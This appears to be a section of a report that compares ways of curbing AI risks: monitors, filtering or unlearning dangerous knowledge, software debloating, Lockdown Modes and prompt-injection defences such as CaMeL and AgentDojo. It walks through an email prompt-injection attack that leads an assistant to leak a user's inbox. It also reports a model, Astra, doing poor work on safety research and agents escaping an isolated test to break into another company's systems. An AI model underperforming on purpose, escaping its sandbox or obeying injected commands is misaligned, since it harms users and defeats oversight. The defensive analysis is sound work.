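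### What monitoring keeps

Despite these weaknesses, a monitor lets a company keep a dangerous skill available to the people who need it. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security specialists looser safeguards. One of its tests involved writing demonstration attacks, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the looser ones. Removing the skill from the model would have denied it to the specialists too. Defenders outside the programme still have the ordinary safeguards, so they lose almost as much as they would from removal.

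Developers can also update a monitor quickly. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, without retraining the much larger model they monitor. OpenAI's staff likewise add protection when testers report a new jailbreak. Such updates protect users only after someone has found the problem, and an update can itself contain a fault, as one from CrowdStrike did.

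Monitors also produce records of their alarms, which can show developers a failure before it becomes an accident. Accident investigators usually lack such evidence. OpenAI uses its alarms to find behaviour that training should correct. For failures that set off no alarm, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes having a model study how users respond, since an annoyed reply can reveal a mistake that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's researchers discovered Astra's poor work similarly, by noticing their own frustration. But OpenAI's records have gaps because it has promised some customers not to retain their data, so it can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation.

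## Taking dangerous knowledge out of models

A company can monitor a language model only while it runs on computers the company controls. If the model had never learned how to make a dangerous virus, the monitor would have less to catch. Engineers could remove the hospital pump's learned module because they knew where it was, but a developer who wants to remove virology from a language model first has to find where the model stores it.

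### Why there may be no part to remove

A large model stores its knowledge in billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. Each mistake slightly changes a large share of the weights, so a paper on flu vaccines adjusts many of the same weights as a page of recipes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that a finished model isn't organised in a way that allows one ability to be removed cleanly.

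Dangerous and useful subjects also overlap. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that making vaccines and making biological weapons require some of the same knowledge. Even a perfect map of a model's weights might not show a clear boundary between the two.

Developers have tried keeping dangerous text out of the training data, altering the weights after training, and training the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in weights they can delete.

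### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning certain facts about virology and laboratory methods. These facts are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone planning a biological attack would need.

Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then select which of the rest to discard. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training. For most of the training, though, the researchers were more cautious and discarded every document with two or more listed words, about 8.4% of the total.

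The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The missing knowledge was also hard to put back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't bring back any of the knowledge.

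The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. They did well when a question came with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. An AI agent that can search the web might find such papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add less, though a beginner might still benefit from having the paper explained. They also tried circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects. This stopped models from using supplied text, but combining supplied text with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tested.

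Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model's ordinary abilities did not drop significantly.

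Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that scores well on test documents can work poorly as a filter. Their highest-scoring classifier needed too much compute to run on everything, so they tried it as a second stage. The resulting filter slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. Kroll and colleagues' warning about trusting classifier scores applies here too.

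Rathi and Radford made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

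Newer studies have found the same trend. Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text, while larger models learn more subject-specific facts, which a filtered model can't learn from the text that remains.

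Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral proteins got 99% of the usual improvement in predicting non-viral mutations but only 36% for viral ones. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so nobody has shown publicly that the trend continues at that size.

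### Unlearning

Unlearning avoids the expense of training a new model, which filtering requires, by modifying a finished one. The developer trains the finished model a little more, aiming to disrupt how it processes dangerous text without changing anything else. One widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random pattern, so that the later layers of the network receive little usable information.

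The model then does badly on tests of the forbidden subject, but often still has the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge instead of removing it. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), further training recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in earlier tests.

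Harmless training can also bring the knowledge back. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), an unlearned model tends to recover the forbidden text while training on something unrelated, whereas a model that never saw the text shouldn't. Unlearning is therefore closer to a restriction than a removal, like a software dose limit that a nurse can dismiss.

Unlearning can also make a model worse at harmless tasks. The survey describes unlearned models that give worse answers to harmless questions when those questions contain words from the forbidden subject.

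Unlearning is more useful to a company that keeps control of the weights. Fine-tuning on dangerous material undid the unlearning from every method tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026). But a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could apply the unlearning again with little compute before giving them access.

### Building weights that can be deleted

If a network has no separate part for virology, its developers can try to create one. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a network on Wikipedia, reserving a few per cent of the units in each layer for biology.

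When training on articles labelled as biology, the network used all its weights to make predictions, but the researchers updated only the reserved ones. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to make predictions without them. They trained the whole network normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

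They then measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 |

Deletion was as durable as the strictest filter and kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. It slowed training by about 5–6%. However, the model had only 254 million weights, and the test used Wikipedia's biology articles as a less dangerous stand-in for weapons research.

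This method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about a million tokens of it. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. If a filter missed the same text, the model would learn from all of it.

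Roland and colleagues built a version with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run gives 16 models, because a developer can switch each module on or off. When half of the training text had no labels, deletion reduced performance on the removed subjects to that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Filtering reduced it only to that of a model 85% of the way through. This measure covers every word in a virology paper, including ordinary ones, so it doesn't show how much a model could help an attacker.

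Confining knowledge to chosen weights doesn't guarantee that it can be removed without harming the rest of the model. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), an earlier form of the technique reduced a model's general performance, and the model became more sensitive to the deletion as training went on. That experiment targeted memorised passages, not whole subjects, and later versions did much less damage. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company hasn't used the modules in any of its commercial models and may never do so.

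### Models that anyone can download

Removal has its clearest advantage in open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. A classifier might catch 95% of harmful requests on a company's servers, but a user who runs their own copy of the model can delete the classifier. The developer can't ban that user's account, send an update or recall the copies. Knowledge removed before release is absent from every copy. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit behind the experiments, argues that a model ignorant of dangerous facts would be little help even if it never refused a request.

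Knowledge kept out of a model can sometimes be restored for little money. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance on viruses for less than $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable texts and the skill to use them.

Finding suitable texts may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless test material they used and its questions had cost more than $200,000 to create, and that dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public. A filter therefore protects best when the information it removes is scarce and people lack the data or skill to restore it.

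Developers can make relearning harder by also training the model against the dangerous text. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion weights caught up on medicine after 100,000 tokens of medical text. A model with this extra training needed about 2.1 million, roughly 20 times as many but still only 0.01% of the text in its original training. The amounts needed in these studies range from 100,000 tokens to hundreds of millions, partly because the studies used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery. We can't predict from these studies how much text a much larger model would need.

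O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve.

For an open-weight model, the realistic alternative to removing dangerous knowledge is often to withhold the model, which would deny it to researchers and small companies. As a compromise, Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer delete the dangerous modules before releasing the weights. The developer could also keep the full model on its own servers, behind monitors, for vetted users.

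The case for removal is weaker when the company runs the model itself, because outsiders can't delete its monitors and vetted users can keep access to the knowledge. Filtering the training data could still add protection against attacks that get past the monitors. But the filter that Chen and colleagues chose was the same kind of classifier that Anthropic uses to screen answers, so both could miss the same dangerous material. That material could then enter the training data and later appear in the model's answers.

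### What the tests of ordinary ability leave out

Most of these studies report little or no damage to ordinary abilities, but some users may still lose something. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their tests of general knowledge because it overlapped with what they were trying to remove. This was sensible for checking side effects, but it means the tests don't measure what a vaccine researcher would lose.

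Rathi and Radford's medical experiment suggests how large that loss could be. Their token-filtered model answered everyday health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. The experiment counted this as a success because the filtering was meant to remove medical knowledge, but it would be a serious loss for a patient.

Filtering errors are a further drawback. According to Shilov and colleagues, less than half of what O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flagged was hazardous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some unwanted abilities but lists high costs, filtering errors and harm to data quality. Computer security may be the hardest case. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defence.

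### Knowledge that a model can work out

A model may also acquire knowledge that its developers thought they had removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short passages quoted in English web pages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research in which models inferred general facts from pieces of information scattered through their training data.

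Maiwald and colleagues found a partial version of this. They fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory results about non-viral proteins, and its predictions about viral mutations improved, closing 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. The same training also helped the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. But when they filtered out only some virus families, the models mostly didn't learn about those families from the others.

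Image generators seem to rebuild unwanted content more easily. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained only on pictures that had passed a safety filter still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. The rate rose to 25.3% after fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures. This may be because a model can assemble an unsafe picture from harmless elements but can't easily guess the result of a laboratory experiment.

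More capable models will probably be better at this kind of inference. One reply in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, an online discussion of the removable modules, is that a model would need more computation to work the knowledge out again than if it already had it. The model might first have to read millions of tokens of virology. That would slow an attacker, but the delay would shrink as computation got cheaper.

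### Dangers that don't come from knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works better for removing precise facts than general tendencies. A model needs particular facts to describe a laboratory method, but it can be abusive without any. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognise such behaviour to avoid it.

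Filtering can interfere with another safeguard, refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones, but the token-filtered model learned the distinction well. The problem therefore came from the method of filtering, not from a lack of medical knowledge.

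Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers, but they didn't test this. It is hard to see what text OpenAI could have removed to stop GPT-6 Astra from doing poor work on safety research. An agent also doesn't need dangerous knowledge to delete the wrong files.

Drawing on the practice of writing safety cases, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) agree in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* with Kletz and the official standards that eliminating a hazard comes first, but say this may not always be possible for the most advanced models. Models learn about weapons from their pretraining data, which they consider too large for developers to design that knowledge out completely. Developers then have to reduce the risk by other means, record the remaining risk and name someone responsible for accepting it.

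The experiments support their point about complete elimination, since even the best filters let some dangerous text through and fine-tuning can restore what they remove. But in their worked example, they then turn to training the model to refuse, without asking how much of the knowledge a filter could remove first. A filter that uses less than 1% of the training computation would probably count as "technically feasible" under the EU's AI Act. For a company that runs its own model, the harder question is whether the filter's protection for everyone else outweighs the harm to people who need the knowledge it removes.

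## Taking tools, permissions and code away

A developer who can't cleanly remove virology knowledge from a language model can still decide which tools the model may use. Tools are easier to find and switch off than knowledge. Developers can also remove parts of ordinary software. Most programs contain features that a particular user never uses, and researchers have measured the effects of deleting them.

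### Deleting unused code

Deleting unused code is called debloating. Any feature can contain a flaw that attackers exploit, so a program with fewer features should have fewer flaws. In *Less is More* (2019), Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis tested debloating on four popular web applications, including the blogging software WordPress. They recorded which code ran while they followed online tutorials and while automated programs clicked at random, crawled the pages and probed them for weaknesses. Then they deleted the code that hadn't run. Deleting unused files made the applications 33% smaller on average, and deleting unused functions (smaller blocks of code) made them 47% smaller. Debloating also removed up to 60% of the serious known vulnerabilities they had traced in an application.

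*Minimalist*, by Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues, analysed the code without running it to find which functions the required features could reach. The method removed 18% of the code and 38% of the known vulnerabilities.

Even more can be deleted from the software around AI models. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) examined 15 containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Up to 80% of a container was unused, and deleting the unused files removed 66% to 99% of its known vulnerabilities.

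Across all 15 containers, about 76% of the listed vulnerabilities disappeared, but only 53 of the 250 rated critical (21%) did. These totals count some flaws several times because the containers share many parts. Many of the other vulnerabilities that disappeared may never have posed a risk. In one container that lost 99% of its vulnerabilities, more than half of the original 887 were listed under a single package of header files, which programmers use to compile software and which don't run by themselves.

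Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, consider such counts a poor measure of security. Patching a known flaw usually takes less work and is less risky than debloating, and debloating removes an unknown flaw only if it happens to be in the deleted code. They also tested ten debloating tools on 20 programs. On the more complex programs, the tools produced a usable result only 22% of the time, and 13% of all attempts gave a program that was sound and robust. Two of the tools were their own, and one of these failed on every program they tried it on.

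### How debloating removes safeguards

*Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of eight debloating tools with versions of 11 programs that two of the researchers had trimmed by hand. Tools that relied on test runs deleted up to 94% of the lines a program needed. The deleted code included error handling and the locks that stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.

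Tests rarely trigger code that does nothing in normal operation, so a tool that deletes whatever didn't run during testing will delete it. The hospital's engineers would make the same mistake if they removed the pump's speed limit because it had gone unused.

In one case, a tool called Blade was trimming code from rm, a standard program for deleting files. When rm works through a folder, it skips two special entries, one for the folder itself and one for the folder above. Blade deleted the code that skips them, then ran the trimmed program to test it. The program deleted a folder of basic system programs, and Blade crashed before finishing.

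Better tests would catch some of these mistakes, but not all. Some error handling runs only when a disk fails or the system runs out of a resource, and the usual tests don't simulate those conditions.

Tools that analyse code without running it made the opposite error, keeping 77% of the unneeded functions on average while deleting almost none that the programs needed. Removing only part of a feature can also be worse than leaving it all in. One tool, which combined test runs with analysis, trimmed the program gzip to only decompress files, but left some of the compression code in place. When told to compress a file, the trimmed program deleted the original without making a compressed copy.

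Debloating can also create new flaws. *LEADER*, a tool that uses a language model, did best in the comparison in *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025). By an automatic checker's count, it removed about 396 vulnerabilities and introduced about 76. Attackers who take control of a program can often build an attack by chaining together snippets of its own code. According to *Is Less Really More?* (2019), debloating may reduce the total number of snippets while creating new ones that are just as useful to an attacker.

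These results favour removing whole features with clear boundaries, chosen by someone who knows what the program is for. Amin Azad and colleagues likewise found that modular applications were much easier to debloat than WordPress.

### Apple's Lockdown Mode

Apple itself chose which features to remove when it introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022. This optional setting is for people, such as journalists and politicians, whom governments might target with commercial spyware. According to Engadget's *iPhone Lockdown Mode*, with the mode on, Messages blocks most attachments and all link previews, FaceTime blocks calls from people the owner hasn't called recently, and some websites load slowly or not at all.

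In March 2026, Apple said it knew of no successful attack by such spyware on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). Outside evidence is consistent with this. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied three attacks by NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus. Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) reports that one of them was never seen to succeed against a phone in Lockdown Mode. For a time, the phones also warned their owners during the attack, so the restriction worked as a monitor too. NSO may later have found a way to avoid triggering the warning.

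None of this gives a success rate, because Apple hasn't said how many people use the mode or how many of them attackers have tried to hack. Good spyware is also hard to detect, and an attacker who encounters a locked-down phone may target one of the owner's colleagues instead.

Lockdown Mode had no known break-ins until November 2026, when a security team called Calif posted a video of a hacked iPhone 18 Pro with the mode turned on. BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* explains that the hack required someone to accept a malicious PDF sent through AirDrop, Apple's short-range file transfer. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, reports that the hack also survived an update to the phone's operating system. This was a demonstration rather than an attack on a real target, but it shows that switching off many routes into a phone doesn't protect the ones left on.

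Apple's Lockdown Mode is optional, so the people who lose useful features are mostly those in the most danger. Apple doesn't have to decide whether blocking attachments would be worthwhile for everyone.

### Prompt injection and the email assistant

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore write a command in a web page or an email that an AI agent may obey as if it came from the user. This is called prompt injection, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all large language models.

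Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarises new messages and sends replies. An attacker sends the user a spam email with hidden instructions for the assistant to collect and forward the inbox's private contents. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant also reads the spam and sends the user's private messages to the attacker, even if the user never opened the spam.

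The attack works only if untrusted text reaches the assistant, the assistant has access to private data, and it has a way to send that data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the attack, but the user loses something different in each case.

Letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, would keep the attacker's spam from reaching it, but the user would have to sort through strangers' mail without help. The attacker could still send malicious mail from a friend's hacked account.

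An email assistant could lose access to the real inbox and run in a test environment with no private data. An attacker who injected a command would then find nothing worth stealing. This is useful for testing, but it removes most of the reason to have an email assistant.

The assistant could instead keep reading everything but lose the ability to send mail freely. It might write drafts for the user to approve, or send messages only to trusted recipients. The user keeps the summaries but gives up some convenience. For many people this is probably the least disruptive of the three options, though they may start approving drafts without reading them.

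Meta's rule is that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The rule's third property covers sending data and also changing things, such as deleting files or making payments, which can do damage without leaking anything.

An agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its connection to the outside before it opens the company's files. Any injected command it picked up on the web would still be in its memory, but the agent would no longer be able to send the files out.

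A detector that scans incoming mail for injected commands would avoid these losses, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who sent 200 different emails would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one through. An assistant that cannot send mail will not send it, however many times the attacker tries.

### Agents designed to withstand injection

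*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) generalizes this reasoning. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents probably cannot offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each of its designs gives up some flexibility.

In one design, the agent must choose all its actions before it reads anything untrusted. A user might ask it to read today's mail and send a summary to a colleague. A command injected into the mail could distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent send a second email or change the recipient. The agent also couldn't respond to a legitimate request in the mail, such as an invitation that needed an answer.

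Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) allows more complicated tasks. It uses two language models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information, such as a date or an address, from untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from.

Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send a contract to the address in Anna's last email, and an attacker has tampered with that email. The second model may extract the attacker's address. But the software records that the address came from an email and that the contract is private, and a rule can forbid sending private files to an address taken from an email unless the user confirms it. This rule is an interlock, in this report's terms. It checks where the data came from, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack.

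*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts an agent to certain parts of a computer or network. If the sandbox permits email at all, an injected command can smuggle data out in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each message separately. But its programs are written in a limited form of Python, and some of the language's features make it hard to prove where information can flow. Someone also has to write the rules, and a bad rule would let data out or block useful work.

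OpenAI took a blunter approach with its own Lockdown Mode, described in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The company launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It switches off or limits many features that connect ChatGPT to outside systems, including agent mode, file downloads and live web access. ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of pages on OpenAI's network.

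Saved copies help because an agent can leak data just by opening a page. If the agent puts a password into the web address it requests, the site's owner can read the password in the site's logs. With saved copies, no request reaches the site. An injected command in a saved page can still corrupt the model's answer, so the mode mainly prevents leaks. Organisations can also allow chosen apps in Lockdown Mode, and each one may create a new way for data to leak. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks the mode stops or how much work its users lose.

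### Restrictions and detectors on the same test

AgentDojo, a test that researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere published in 2024, comes closer to directly comparing removal with monitoring than almost anything else in this report. It gives an agent 97 tasks, such as handling email, booking travel and making bank payments, and injects commands into the material the agent reads. The researchers tried several defences on the same model, GPT-4o. One was a detector, a separate model that scanned what the tools returned and stopped the agent if it found an injected command. Another was a tool filter, which made the agent choose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted data, then removed the rest.

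| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | About half |
| Detector | 41% | About 8% |
| Tool filter | 73% | About 7% |

The two defences stopped about the same share of attacks, but the detector's false alarms prevented the agent from completing more than a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The tool filter had no measurable effect on task completion, since it removes tools the task doesn't require, such as the tool for sending mail when the agent is asked only to summarise it.

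The filter works less well when the agent can't predict which tools it will need. It also can't help when the tools needed for the task are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. For example, an assistant that has to send a reply needs a tool for sending messages, which the attacker can also use.

CaMeL deals with some of those cases. In a later version of their paper, its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a drop of about one-twelfth. "Provable" means that the software enforces its rules whatever the models do, but those rules may not cover every possible harm. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text processing as an ordinary agent, so it would be slower and more expensive to run.

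The comparison is unfair to detectors because GPT-4o and the detector are both old. The best classifiers now raise far fewer false alarms, as Anthropic's results on harmful requests show, so a modern detector might make an agent fail very few tasks. But the comparison also favours detectors, because the AgentDojo attacks didn't adapt to the defence. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tailored attacks to 12 published defences, several of them detectors, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The 8% attack success rate with a detector can therefore rise sharply once attackers study the detector, whereas studying CaMeL's software helps them only if they find a gap in its rules or a flaw in its code.

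The evidence favours restriction as a defence against data theft by prompt injection wherever a task can do without one of the three ingredients. It has little bearing on other failures. Meta warns, for instance, that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

### Restrictions in name only

A restriction protects only if it makes the forbidden action impossible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test got out and broke into another company's systems.

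Amin Azad and colleagues describe a WordPress donation plugin that attackers could exploit even after a site's owner had disabled it. Disabling the plugin hid it from users, but its code stayed on the server and still answered requests. Deleting the code would have removed the vulnerability.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. An agent that borrows an employee's login to read one sales report may also be able to change prices or delete customers' records. The agent may be told only to read, but the model can ignore that instruction or an attacker can override it. A separate login that can open only that report is a much stronger restriction.

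Engineers can test a restriction by attempting the forbidden action from inside the system, as an attacker would. They need to repeat the test when they add a tool or replace the model, because a more capable agent may find a route that an earlier one missed. Even so, a restriction usually needs less upkeep than a monitor that has to judge every action.

### Leaving out agency itself

Some researchers would go further and remove the ability to act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors warn that AI agents may deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as protecting themselves. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would develop theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer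 was.

A researcher could ask such a system for the probability that each of ten drug candidates would work, then decide which to test. Because the system would have no goals, its answers should not be biased toward a particular outcome. Researchers don't yet know whether training can reliably produce a system without goals. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to work on this question.

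The main objection to removing an AI system's tools and permissions is that the system becomes less useful. An agent can repair a program overnight, while a system that only answers questions leaves the repair to a person. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued more broadly in 2016, before today's agents existed, that agents would outcompete AI that only gives advice, because they don't have to wait for people and can learn faster by choosing what to try next. If he is right, a company that removes its AI's ability to act will lose customers to one that doesn't, and the hazard will move to the second company.

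A related objection is that someone could add the agency back. A short program could repeatedly query a Scientist AI for the action that would best achieve a goal, take that action and report the result to the model. The combined system would be an agent, even if the model itself had no goals. Keeping agency out would therefore require controlling who used the model and what they connected it to.

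Bengio and co-authors expect that others may build agents anyway, and suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for those agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would block the action if the chance was too high. Here, removing agency is a way to make a better monitor, because a Scientist AI would have no goals that might lead it to side with the agent it watches.

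The guardrail would still have the ordinary problems of monitors. Suppose it estimated every risk correctly and blocked any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. An agent that took 10,000 actions just under that limit, with independent risks, would have about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. A stricter limit would reduce that risk but block more useful work. Withholding the tools that could do serious harm would lower the risk of every action, including those the guardrail misjudged.
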